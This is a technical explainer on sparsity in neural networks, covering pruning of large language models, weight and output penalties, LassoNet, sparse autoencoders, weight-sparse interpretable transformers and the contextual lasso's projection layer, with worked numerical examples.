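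Removing more weights makes a model faster and smaller but worse at predicting text. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of LLaMA-2-7B with 90% of its weights removed that responds 2.5 times faster and uses 4.6 times less memory. The paper's own method removes weights in stages and retrains a small share of the remaining ones between stages. With 90% of the weights removed, it reaches a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text, where lower is better) of 20.98, compared with 27.98 for the best earlier method tested and 5.47 for the original model. It chooses which weights to remove by multiplying each weight's absolute value by the average size of the error's slope with respect to that weight. Removing the smallest weights without regard to the slopes gives a perplexity in the tens of thousands.

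None of this makes the output sparse. A pruned language model still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### Two penalties

Pruning usually starts from a trained network. A penalty can instead push numbers towards zero during training, and it can act on the weights or on the outputs. If the network has weights w₁, w₂, … and the training data have n cases with contexts z₁, …, zₙ, the two L1 penalties are

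weight penalty: λ Σₖ |wₖ|

output penalty: λ · (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ |βⱼ(zᵢ)|.

The output penalty is the average L1 norm of the linear models the network produces. Thompson and colleagues cap this average instead of adding it to the error, and leave the network's weights dense.

Under either penalty, training can only change the weights. The derivatives with respect to a single weight wₖ are

weight penalty: λ sign(wₖ)

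output penalty: λ · (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ sign(βⱼ(zᵢ)) · ∂βⱼ(zᵢ)/∂wₖ.

The weight penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever the data. The output penalty's effect on a weight depends on all the coefficients the weight influences across the training contexts, and it can push the weight away from zero. Suppose a coefficient is β(z) = 1 + wz and the training contexts are z = −1 and z = 0. With w = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.5 and 1, and their average is 0.75. Raising w to 1 changes them to 0 and 1, which lowers the average to 0.5. The output penalty therefore pushes w up from 0.5, while the weight penalty pushes it towards 0, where both coefficients would be 1.

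The weight penalty also depends on how the network represents a function. A ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and returns max(0, sum). If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still outputs the same coefficients. But for a unit with one incoming weight of 2, one outgoing weight of 3 and no bias, the sum of the absolute values rises from 5 to 20.3. The output penalty stays the same because it depends only on the linear models.

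The L0 "norm", an alternative to the L1 norm, counts the nonzero entries. It doesn't shrink the entries that remain, but it changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. In 2017, Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma got around this for weights by multiplying each weight by a random gate and penalising the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly with the gates' probabilities. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the random gates with deterministic ones and removes whole components of a network at once. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights this way made it run 2.2 times as fast on a desktop graphics card. Some coefficient networks place similar gates on features instead of weights.

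### Neither kind of sparsity implies the other

Take a coefficient network whose last hidden layer has 10 units and whose output layer produces 10 coefficients, with no output biases. There are 100 weights between the two layers. We prune 90 of them and keep only the 10 that come from one hidden unit, h₁. Each coefficient is then

ηⱼ(z) = vⱼ h₁(z),

where vⱼ is one of the remaining weights. Suppose that z lies between −1 and 1 and that h₁(z) = max(0, 3 + z). The unit's output is always between 2 and 4, so all 10 coefficients are nonzero in every context. The output layer has lost 90% of its weights, and the linear model still uses every feature.

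The pruning did make the network less flexible, because all 10 coefficients now rise and fall together in fixed proportions. If we had instead kept the 10 weights that lead into the first coefficient, the share of zero weights would be the same, but the other nine coefficients would be zero for every input, so the linear model would have one feature instead of 10.

For the opposite case, take a network with one contextual feature and two raw outputs,

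η(z) = (1 + z, 1 − z).

Its two weights are 1 and −1 and its two biases are both 1, so none of its numbers is zero. We then apply the lasso's soft thresholding to the outputs, with θ = 1:

| z | Dense coefficients η(z) | Sparse coefficients β(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| −0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
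| 3 | (4, −2) | (3, −1) |

For any z between −2 and 2, at most one coefficient is nonzero. The linear model uses the first feature when z is positive and the second when z is negative. Outside that range, both coefficients are nonzero, as in the last row, because one of the raw values is negative enough for its absolute value to exceed the threshold. Pruning can't simplify this network, because setting any of its four numbers to zero would change the coefficients, even if z is limited to values between −2 and 2.

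### Which zero weights remove a feature

The examples suggest that the position of the zero weights matters more than their number. If the last hidden layer has K units, a raw coefficient is

ηⱼ(z) = bⱼ + vⱼ₁h₁(z) + … + vⱼ_K h_K(z).

If the bias bⱼ and all the incoming weights vⱼ₁, …, vⱼ_K are zero, the coefficient ηⱼ(z) is zero for every z, so the model never uses feature j. If only the incoming weights are zero, the coefficient equals bⱼ in every context, so the feature has an ordinary linear effect.

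An L1 penalty on single weights is unlikely to clear exactly these K + 1 numbers for a feature. A group penalty can, because it keeps or removes a whole set of weights together. The penalty in Deleu and Bengio (2021), in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning*, is the group lasso,

λ Σ_g √|g| · ‖w_g‖₂,

where w_g is the list of weights in group g, |g| is how many there are, and ‖w_g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. After each ordinary training step, the method multiplies every group by max(0, 1 − τ/‖w_g‖₂), where τ depends on the step size and the penalty strength. With τ = 1, the group (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (2.4, 3.2). The group (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, becomes (0, 0).

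This formula holds for plain gradient descent, but most deep learning uses optimisers that scale the step differently for each weight. Deleu and Bengio showed that finding the multiplier then requires solving an equation numerically. They hoped to save memory and computation, and their groups were mainly parts of image and language networks. In a coefficient network, grouping each coefficient's incoming weights with its bias would select features instead, but the same features for all contexts.

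ReLU units make one exception possible. They output exactly zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so a coefficient can vanish in some contexts even though its incoming weights are nonzero. Suppose that z is a flat's distance from the city centre in kilometres and that the elevator coefficient depends on a single unit:

β(z) = 4 · max(0, z − 5).

The coefficient is zero within 5 kilometres of the centre and reaches 20 at a distance of 10, much like the pattern in Beijing. But it stays at zero across that range only because the bias is zero and every unit that feeds the coefficient is inactive there. If a second unit, max(0, 8 − z), also feeds it, at least one of the two is active at any distance, and the coefficient can be zero only at an isolated point where the two terms cancel. Pruning makes regions of exact zeros more likely because it leaves fewer units per coefficient. But the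 analyst can't use a penalty on the weights to control where those regions are or how many features a typical case uses.

### Why penalised outputs are small but not zero

The lasso produces exact zeros by applying an L1 penalty to its coefficients. In most networks, applying the same penalty to the outputs is not enough to produce exact zeros, for two reasons.

Some networks can't make a coefficient exactly zero in only one region of contexts. Kadra and colleagues built their mesomorphic networks from GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. For a weighted sum of −2, a ReLU outputs 0 and a GELU about −0.05. A network of linear layers and GELU units computes an analytic function, one that a power series describes around every point. If such a function is zero throughout any region, however small, it is zero everywhere. Its coefficients can therefore be zero for all inputs, or pass through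 zero as they change sign, but a coefficient that is positive in one district can't be exactly zero throughout the next, and the L1 penalty can only make it small there.

A ReLU network could represent the zeros, but ordinary training tends to miss them. Suppose a number is at 0.03, only the penalty acts on it, and each training step moves it by 0.1. It goes to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and so on. Smaller steps make the swings smaller but don't end them. Deleu and Bengio point out that this kind of training usually doesn't produce sparse weights either, so practitioners delete the small ones afterwards. The remedy for weights is a proximal step, which applies a threshold after each ordinary step, as the group multiplier above does. In this example the threshold is 0.1, so 0.03 becomes exactly zero.

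A proximal step works on weights because each weight is a stored number that the optimiser can set directly. The network computes each coefficient βⱼ(z), so changing it in one context requires changing weights that also affect other contexts and usually other coefficients. The threshold therefore has to be part of the network and act on η(z) at every prediction. The contextual lasso uses a projection layer for this, and other designs multiply each feature by a gate.

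Rounding small coefficients to zero after training is simpler but less reliable. If 50 features all equal 1 and each has a coefficient of 0.01, each one looks negligible, but removing them all lowers the prediction by 0.5. Because the rounding happens after training, training does not adjust the network to compensate. The number of features in the explanation also depends on a cut-off that the analyst picks by hand.

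### Removing input features through the weights

A third group of methods sets weights to zero to select features. They fall between pruning and sparse outputs, since they penalize the weights but aim to learn which inputs matter. Sparse weights alone don't select features, because an input can affect the prediction through several paths (*Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models*, 2026). If a feature feeds 100 hidden units and pruning cuts 99 of the connections, the model still uses the feature.

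The group lasso solves this by grouping all the weights that lead out of each input feature. When all the weights in a group become zero, the network no longer uses that feature. *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks* (Pal and Singh, 2026) applies this penalty to a Siamese network, which passes pairs of cases through the same weights and learns to place similar cases close together. Pal and Singh tested it on 12 datasets with 6 to 7,070 features.

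LassoNet takes a different route. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a linear model to an ordinary neural network g,

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ + g(x),

and minimise the prediction error plus λ(|θ₁| + … + |θₚ|). A constraint ties the two parts together. For every feature j and every unit k in the first hidden layer,

|Wⱼₖ| ≤ M · |θⱼ|,

where Wⱼₖ is the weight from the feature to the unit and M is a number that the analyst chooses. With M = 10 and θⱼ = 0.02, none of the feature's weights into the hidden layer can exceed 0.2 in absolute value. If the penalty sets θⱼ to zero, they must all be zero too, and the feature disappears from the whole network. M = 0 gives the ordinary lasso, and a very large M gives an ordinary network with almost no constraint.

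Training starts with all the features and raises λ step by step until none remain, which gives a series of models to choose from. Starting from the sparsest model and adding features led to worse predictions. As a check, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features in the Boston housing data. The model with the lowest test error kept 13 features, 12 of them real.

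Unlike the coefficients of a linear model, the θⱼ don't describe a feature's effect, because g uses the same feature. For example, if the outcome depends on xⱼ² and xⱼ is spread evenly around zero, the best straight line is flat. But θⱼ must still be nonzero for the feature to enter the network, so the hidden units have to cancel the slope it adds. According to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), when there are many features and few cases, LassoNet also tends to favour features whose link to the outcome is a coincidence of the training data.

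A more recent related method, *LassoFlexNet* (Lui, Chi and colleagues, 2026), first gives every column of a table its own learned encoding and then selects columns with a variant of the group lasso. The standard proximal methods became unstable in this design, so Lui and colleagues developed an optimiser that removes columns gradually. A column that the network has dropped can't have affected any prediction, but the list of remaining columns is the same for every case and doesn't show how much each one contributed to a particular result. Selection alone therefore doesn't justify the claim in their plain-language summary that users can see exactly which columns drove each prediction.

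The same limitation applies to LassoNet and the group lasso. In the Beijing data, the elevator feature matters on the outskirts, so a method that selects features once for the whole city must either keep it in the centre too or drop it everywhere. The selected features also still feed into an ordinary neural network, which has no coefficients to read.

### Sparse activations

An activation is the value that a hidden unit outputs for a particular input. Unlike weights, activations change with the input, so different activations can be zero for different inputs. Sparse activations resemble sparse outputs in this respect.

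The best-known use of sparse activations is the sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations in a more readable form. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their autoencoder approximates a list a of the model's activations by

a ≈ d₀ + f₁(a)d₁ + f₂(a)d₂ + …,

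where each dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder has learned and each fᵢ(a) is the activation of one of its hidden units. The largest version had about 34 million such units. On average fewer than 300 were active for a given token, which is less than one in 100,000. One of the units is active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

The training objective includes an L1 penalty on the activations. Here the penalty does lead to exact zeros, because the units are ReLUs, which output zero whenever the penalty pushes their weighted sum below zero. A coefficient network with a threshold produces zeros in the same way, and the formula too has the shape of a linear model with sparse, input-dependent coefficients. In a pricing model, however, the coefficients multiply features such as the floor area or the number of bathrooms, whose meaning the reader knows in advance. Here they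 multiply the dᵢ, and Templeton and colleagues had to work out what each dᵢ stands for from the texts that activate it. The sum also approximates the language model's internal state instead of predicting an outcome.

Sparse activations inside a coefficient network don't make its output sparse. In the example with 10 coefficients, a single active hidden unit made all of them nonzero. The zeros have to be in the output layer, where each unit corresponds to one explanatory feature.

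### Sparse weights that people can read

Researchers have mostly used sparse weights to make networks faster or to select features, and sparse outputs to make individual predictions readable. Thompson and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their work with Deleu and Bengio's. Two recent projects, however, use sparse weights to make a network easier to understand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task. The sparse models' circuits were about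 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. Another circuit, which closes nested lists, estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, even in ordinary models of similar ability, which is much stronger evidence for their explanation than its plausibility alone.

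Most nonzero weights in these models still have no simple rule for where they affect predictions, though far more have one than in ordinary models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on average over new texts, the places it described accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and other places for at most 25%. Rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% of those from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

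Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, whereas pruning reduces computation. They also haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The circuits in a network with sparse weights show how it arrives at an answer. A coefficient network can have sparse weights as well as sparse outputs, and the sparse weights might make it easier to follow how the network computes coefficients from the context.

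*Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a readable formula. Its method learns the probability that each weight belongs in the network and keeps those with a probability above one half. Inputs can also skip directly to any layer, so the network can shrink to a linear model if the true relation is linear. In a standard design, every input has to pass through all the hidden layers. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the method classified 97% of the images correctly with 935 weights. An ordinary linear classifier for the same images has 7,840 weights, one for each pairing of the 784 pixels with the 10 digits.

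With so few weights, it is practical to trace the active paths, the unbroken chains of remaining weights from an input to the output. These paths show which inputs the network uses and whether an input acts linearly or through hidden units. Høyheim and colleagues also derive exact explanations of single predictions from the network itself, whereas SHAP explanations are usually approximate.

ReLU units offer a simple way to see how an explanation can be exact. Consider the small network

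f(x) = 2x₁ + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 1).

When x₂ is below 1, the hidden unit is inactive and the prediction is 2x₁. When x₂ is above 1, the prediction is −3 + 2x₁ + 3x₂. For each case, the network is a linear model whose coefficients, (2, 0) or (2, 3), are the slopes of the prediction. Every ReLU network has this property, but in a dense one nearly all the coefficients are nonzero for every case. Removing weights can therefore produce sparse linear models that differ from case to case, without a coefficient network. But the method penalizes the number of weights, and a single path is enough to give a feature a nonzero coefficient. An analyst who wants each prediction to use about three features has to limit the number of nonzero coefficients directly.

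## Setting coefficients to zero by projection: the contextual lasso

The simplest way to get a sparse linear model for every case is to estimate each case's coefficients directly, without a network. Yamada, Takeuchi and colleagues (2016) did this in *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression*, using the activity levels of 1,106 genes to predict how toxic drugs are to cancer cells. They expected different genes to matter for different drugs.

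### One set of coefficients per case

With n cases and p features, there are n × p coefficients to estimate from only n outcomes. Yamada and colleagues trained on 48 drugs at a time, which means 53,088 coefficients and 48 outcomes. To make the problem solvable, the localized lasso uses a graph that links similar cases, and minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·βᵢ)² + λ₁ Σᵢₖ rᵢₖ ‖βᵢ − βₖ‖₂ + λ₂ Σᵢ ‖βᵢ‖₁².

Here βᵢ is the coefficient vector of case i, and rᵢₖ is the strength of the link between cases i and k, or zero if they have no link.

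The middle term comes from the network lasso, which David Hallac, Jure Leskovec and Stephen Boyd introduced in 2015. The term pulls the coefficients of linked cases together. Because it uses the distance between the coefficients rather than the squared distance, it can make them exactly equal, just as the L1 penalty can make a coefficient exactly zero. Cases then form clusters, and all the cases in a cluster share one model. *Localized Linear Regression in Networked Data* (Jung and Tran, 2019) derives a condition on the graph under which the network lasso learns the local models accurately from a few known outcomes. But the network lasso doesn't select features, so its models are dense.

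The last term penalizes the squared L1 norm of each case's coefficients, which makes them sparse. If a case has a single coefficient of 1, adding a second of 0.01 raises the squared norm from 1 to 1.0201, which is enough to keep a weak feature out. If all the coefficients are zero, adding one of 0.01 raises it by only 0.0001, so a case almost always keeps at least one feature. Yamada and colleagues wanted this property because many of their local models lost every feature under a strong ordinary L1 penalty. Thompson and colleagues see it as a drawback because some contexts may have no relevant features.

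On the drug data, the localized lasso had an average error of 0.760, compared with 0.812 for the elastic net, 0.926 for the ordinary lasso and 1.007 for the network lasso. The localized lasso gave about 63 genes a nonzero coefficient for at least one drug, while the network lasso used more than 1,000 genes.

The localized lasso doesn't scale well to large datasets, because each new case adds p coefficients to estimate. For the Beijing model, with five explanatory features and 15,000 training sales, it would estimate 75,000 coefficients. Each round of its algorithm also inverts, for every feature, a matrix with one row and one column per case. With standard methods for dense matrices, doubling the number of cases makes each inversion take about eight times as long.

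The localized lasso also has trouble with new cases, because it doesn't learn a function from context to coefficients. To price a new flat, the analyst must link it to flats in the training data and solve another optimisation problem, which finds the coefficients closest overall to those of the linked flats. Without any links, the method averages the coefficients of all the training cases, and an average of many different sparse vectors is usually dense. *A Bayesian approach to multi-task learning with network lasso* (2021) points out that the results also depend on how the analyst builds the graph.

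### A budget for the average case

The contextual lasso replaces the separate coefficient vectors with a coefficient network β(z). Thompson and colleagues train it to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ·β(zᵢ), yᵢ) subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ‖β(zᵢ)‖₁ ≤ λ.

The function ℓ measures the prediction error, using squared error for a price and logistic loss for a yes-or-no outcome. Any differentiable loss would work. Here λ is a budget, not a penalty strength. With an unlimited budget, the method is the same as one of the simpler contextual explanation networks.

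The number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of cases. Thompson and colleagues give the network about 32 weights for each pairing of an explanatory feature with a contextual one. For Beijing, that is about 320 weights instead of 75,000 coefficients. The network also makes the graph unnecessary, because the coefficients it outputs change continuously with location and are therefore similar for flats that are very close together.

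### The projection layer step by step

The contextual features pass through three hidden layers of ReLU units to an output layer with one unit per explanatory feature. This gives the dense coefficients η(z). The projection layer then takes the dense coefficients of all n training cases together and replaces them with the closest ones that meet the budget:

minimise Σᵢ ‖η(zᵢ) − βᵢ‖² subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ‖βᵢ‖₁ ≤ λ.

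As with the lasso, we can swap the constraint for a penalty and minimise the squared distance plus 2θ times the sum of all the L1 norms, for some θ ≥ 0. We can then solve for each coefficient separately by minimising (η − β)² + 2θ|β|. The solution is the lasso's soft thresholding, with the same θ for every feature and case.

It remains to find θ. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the absolute values of all n × p dense coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest. If k of them survive, thresholding lowers their sum by kθ, and what is left must equal the total budget nλ. Therefore

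θ = (μ₁ + … + μₖ − nλ) / k.

The algorithm, which Thompson and colleagues adapted from a 2008 method by John Duchi and colleagues for a single vector, has three steps:

1. Sort the absolute values of all the dense coefficients.
2. Calculate the candidate θ for each k, and keep the one for the largest k at which μₖ is still greater than the candidate.
3. Apply soft thresholding with this θ to every coefficient.

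Suppose two cases have dense coefficients η₁ = (3, −1, 0.5) and η₂ = (0.2, 2, −0.4), and the average budget is 2 per case, so the total budget is 4.

| k | μₖ | Candidate θ | Is μₖ greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (3 − 4)/1 = −1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | (6 − 4)/3 ≈ 0.67 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | (6.5 − 4)/4 ≈ 0.63 | no |
| 5 | 0.4 | (6.9 − 4)/5 = 0.58 | no |
| 6 | 0.2 | (7.1 − 4)/6 ≈ 0.52 | no |

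The threshold is 2/3, and the sparse coefficients are (2.33, −0.33, 0) and (0, 1.33, 0). Their L1 norms are 2.67 and 1.33, which average 2.

The projection should leave the dense coefficients unchanged if they already meet the budget, but the published pseudocode omits this check. For a single case with coefficients (0.5, 0.2) and a budget of 1, it would give a threshold θ of −0.15 and increase the coefficients to (0.65, 0.35). An implementation therefore has to set θ to zero whenever the formula gives a negative value.

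### Why the cases share one budget

We could instead project each case separately, so that no case has an L1 norm above 2. The threshold would then be 1 for the first case and 0.2 for the second, giving (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.8, −0.2). The first case would lose a feature with a dense coefficient of −1, while the second would keep one with a dense coefficient of only −0.4.

Under separate projection, a context whose dense coefficients have an L1 norm above 2 ends up with a norm of exactly 2, so it keeps at least one feature. A context with a norm below 2 keeps all its features, however small their coefficients are. With a shared budget, every coefficient has to exceed the same threshold to stay nonzero. One context can keep all its features while another keeps none, and contexts where the features matter more can use a larger part of the budget.

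### Training through the projection

To train the network, we need to know how the sparse coefficients change when the dense ones do. If the budget is binding and k coefficients survive, the derivative for any two surviving coefficients a and b is

∂βₐ/∂η_b = 1[a = b] − sign(βₐ) · sign(β_b) / k,

where 1[a = b] is 1 if a and b are the same coefficient and 0 otherwise. If either one is zero after thresholding, the derivative is zero. Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn (2023), in *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs*, proved this formula for a related projection. Standard software can also get the same derivatives by differentiating the algorithm automatically.

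In the example, raising the dense coefficient of 3 to 3.3 raises the threshold by 0.1. The corresponding sparse coefficient therefore rises by only 0.2, and the other two surviving coefficients, one of which is in the other case, each shrink by 0.1. Because all cases share one budget, raising one coefficient can shrink others in the same case and in other cases, although with thousands of cases any single case has little effect on the rest.

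A coefficient at zero gives the network no direct training signal, because a small change in its dense value doesn't affect the prediction. It can become nonzero again if the threshold falls or if training on other contexts changes the shared weights. But if a feature's coefficient is zero in every training context, training can't adjust the weights that lead into its output unit. Starting with a tight budget could therefore exclude a useful feature early in training.

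Most deep learning updates the weights after each mini-batch, a small random part of the data. The contextual lasso can do this too, with a threshold calculated from the mini-batch alone. With a batch of one case, this would be the same as projecting each case separately, with all the drawbacks of that method. With larger batches, the threshold should be closer to the one for the full data. After training, all the training cases pass through the network once more to calculate the final threshold.

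### A fixed threshold for new cases

For new cases, the network reuses the final threshold from the training data instead of running the algorithm again. With a threshold of 2/3, as in the example, a new case with dense coefficients (4, −2, 1) gets (3.33, −1.33, 0.33). The L1 norm of these is 5, which is allowed to exceed the budget of 2 because the budget applies only to the average over the training cases. A new case with (0.5, −0.6, 0.3) loses all three features, and its prediction is just the intercept for that context. Projecting each new case separately would reduce the first to (2, 0, 0) and leave the second unchanged. Projecting new cases in batches would make the predicted price of a flat depend on which other flats were in the batch.

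One threshold applies to all the features, so the software by Thompson and colleagues standardises them before training and converts the coefficients back to the original units afterwards.

### Groups and sign constraints

An analyst may want the model to keep or drop related columns, such as the terms of a curve, as a group. The grouped version of the contextual lasso applies the algorithm to the lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, then rescales each vector to its new length. The group lasso treats groups of weights in much the same way.

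Thompson and colleagues grouped coefficients to predict the progression of Parkinson's disease from 16 voice measurements, with age and sex as the context. They represented each measurement by five terms of a smooth curve, so the network outputs 80 coefficients in 16 groups. For women, the curve for one measure of turbulent noise in speech is zero everywhere at age 70 but not at 75. Within each context, the prediction is still linear in the 80 terms but not in the measurements. Grouping therefore allows curved effects, but the reader has to interpret a curve for each measurement instead of a single number.

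An analyst can also require a coefficient to be non-negative, as Thompson and colleagues did for elevators and renovation in Beijing. The layer sets any dense coefficient with the wrong sign to zero and then runs the algorithm as usual. They prove that this solves the constrained problem exactly. If the second feature's coefficient in the example must not be negative, its −1 in the first case becomes 0 and the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The results are (2.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0), so the other coefficients use the budget that the constraint freed.

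### A path of budgets

The analyst usually doesn't know the right budget in advance. Thompson and colleagues first train the network without a budget and measure the average L1 norm of its coefficients. They then lower the budget from that value to zero in equal steps, using 50 values in all, and start each round of training from the weights of the previous one. They use data held back from training to choose the budget.

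Starting from the previous weights is faster than starting from random ones. More importantly, according to Thompson and colleagues, it leads to better networks, because the training problem is not convex and gradient descent can end in a poor solution. Going from loose to tight budgets also lets every feature influence the network before the threshold can remove it. The time to fit all 50 networks grew roughly in proportion to the number of cases and the number of explanatory features.

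### Undoing the shrinkage

Like the ordinary lasso, the contextual lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps. The network can't compensate by producing larger dense coefficients, because if all the surviving coefficients grew by 1 in absolute value, the threshold would also rise by 1 and the result would be the same. Shrinkage can help when data are scarce or noisy, because it makes the estimates more stable, but with plenty of data it mainly makes the effects look too small.

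The relaxed fit reduces this bias with a second network. Thompson and colleagues record which coefficients the first network sets to zero in each context and train the second network, without a budget, on the remaining ones. The final coefficients are a weighted average,

(1 − γ) · β(z) + γ · βᴾ(z),

where βᴾ(z) comes from the second network and γ is between 0 and 1. If the first network gives (2.33, −0.33, 0) and the second gives (2.9, −0.9, 0), then γ = 0.5 gives about (2.62, −0.62, 0). The analyst chooses γ on held-out data, which takes almost no extra computation once both networks exist.

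In simulations, the relaxed fit predicted only slightly better, but it selected fewer features and chose the right ones more often, especially in large samples. A likely reason is that without relaxation, the only way to reduce shrinkage is to loosen the budget, which lets in irrelevant features.

The relaxed fit can also make the coefficients jump. In the first network, a coefficient falls gradually to zero as the context changes. The second network has no threshold, so its coefficient can still be large where the first network's zeros begin. One flat could then get a large elevator premium and its neighbour none, although nothing about their locations justifies the difference.

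Thompson and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. When several features are highly correlated, the method may pick one more or less arbitrarily. They suggest that a squared penalty could fix this. The method also can't guarantee that a feature is left out in every context. They propose fixing this with an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights, as in LassoNet, but the first layer of a coefficient network receives only the contextual features, so the penalty would remove those rather than explanatory features. Removing an explanatory feature requires a group penalty on its output unit.

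### From one outcome to a graph

Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn extended the idea from one outcome to a whole system of variables. They model each variable as a linear function of the others,

xₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼₖ(z) + noise,

and draw an arrow from variable j to variable k wherever wⱼₖ(z) is nonzero. The arrows must form a directed acyclic graph, which means that no path along them leads back to its starting point. Both the arrows and their directions may change with the context.

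The network outputs one coefficient for each possible arrow, and the projection has two steps. The first removes the cycles. No formula exists for this step, so the layer runs gradient descent on a smooth function that is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. This is slow, since the computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables. The second step applies soft thresholding with a threshold shared by all cases, as in the contextual lasso. Thresholding can remove arrows but never add any, so it can't create a cycle.

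Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn applied the method to a survey in which 1,885 people reported their use of 18 drugs, with scores for neuroticism and sensation-seeking as the context. They chose the budget so that the average graph had five arrows out of a possible 306. People with high scores had denser graphs than people with low or moderate ones. The arrow between cannabis and legal highs pointed in opposite directions for a person with low scores and a person with high scores. They don't interpret the arrows as causes.

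*ProDAG* (2024) uses a similar projection to obtain a probability distribution over sparse acyclic graphs instead of a single graph. When the relations between variables are nonlinear, a neural network represents them, and the projection makes the weights of its first hidden layer sparse rather than its outputs.

### What theory covers

Statisticians have proved how quickly the ordinary lasso's errors shrink as the data grow and under what conditions it selects the right features. No such theorems exist for the contextual lasso, although in simulations with enough data it sets almost exactly the right coefficients to zero. Thompson and colleagues explain that the projection layer makes results for ordinary neural networks inapplicable, and that they knew of no statistical guarantees for networks with layers that solve a convex optimisation problem.

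The projection layer is less of an obstacle once training is over. The threshold is then a fixed number, and two ReLU units can compute soft thresholding exactly:

sign(η) · max(|η| − θ, 0) = max(0, η − θ) − max(0, −η − θ).

The trained contextual lasso is therefore an ordinary ReLU network with one extra layer, so results on what such networks can represent apply to it. A full theory would still have to account for the shared budget during training and show that the network sets the right coefficients to zero.

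*A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks* (Wu Fung, 2024) proves a bound for networks whose output is the fixed point of a contraction, an operation that brings any two points closer together. These networks are related to those with optimisation layers. Such a bound limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, but it doesn't establish that the network sets the right outputs to zero.

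Lin, Zhang and Michailidis (2025) came closer in *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees*, using networks that output the coefficients themselves. They also model each variable as a linear function of the others, but their graphs are undirected. They bound the error of the estimated coefficients by the sum of the error that remains even with the best network of the chosen size and the error that comes from having limited data.

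For squared-error loss and ReLU networks, the bound on the coefficients' squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2m/(2m+q)), where n is the sample size, q is the number of contextual features, and m measures how smooth the true coefficient functions are. If m = 2, halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as much data with two contextual features and about 11 times as much with ten.

Lin and colleagues set small coefficients to zero after training instead of using a sparsity penalty. They choose the cut-off at a visible gap in the distribution of coefficient sizes. They prove that this finds the strong connections on average, provided that the features vary enough in every context and a clear gap separates strong coefficients from weak ones.

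The gap condition is hard to satisfy when sparsity varies. If the elevator coefficient falls continuously from a large value in the suburbs to zero in the centre, it takes every value in between, so there is no gap. When the contexts form a continuous region and the coefficients change continuously across it, the condition holds only if each coefficient is strong everywhere or weak everywhere. The condition is more plausible for separate contexts, such as different hospitals.

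Older methods without neural networks have guarantees for zeros that depend on the context. *Local Adaptive Grouped Regularization and its Oracle Properties for Varying Coefficient Regression* fits a local model around each location. It proves that if a coefficient is truly zero at a location, the probability that its estimate is exactly zero approaches 1 as the data grow. The nonzero estimates become as accurate as if the analyst had known in advance which coefficients were zero. *Locally sparse estimator of generalized varying coefficient model for asynchronous longitudinal data* (2022) has a similar result for a coefficient that changes over time and is zero during some periods. In both papers, the context has only one or two dimensions.

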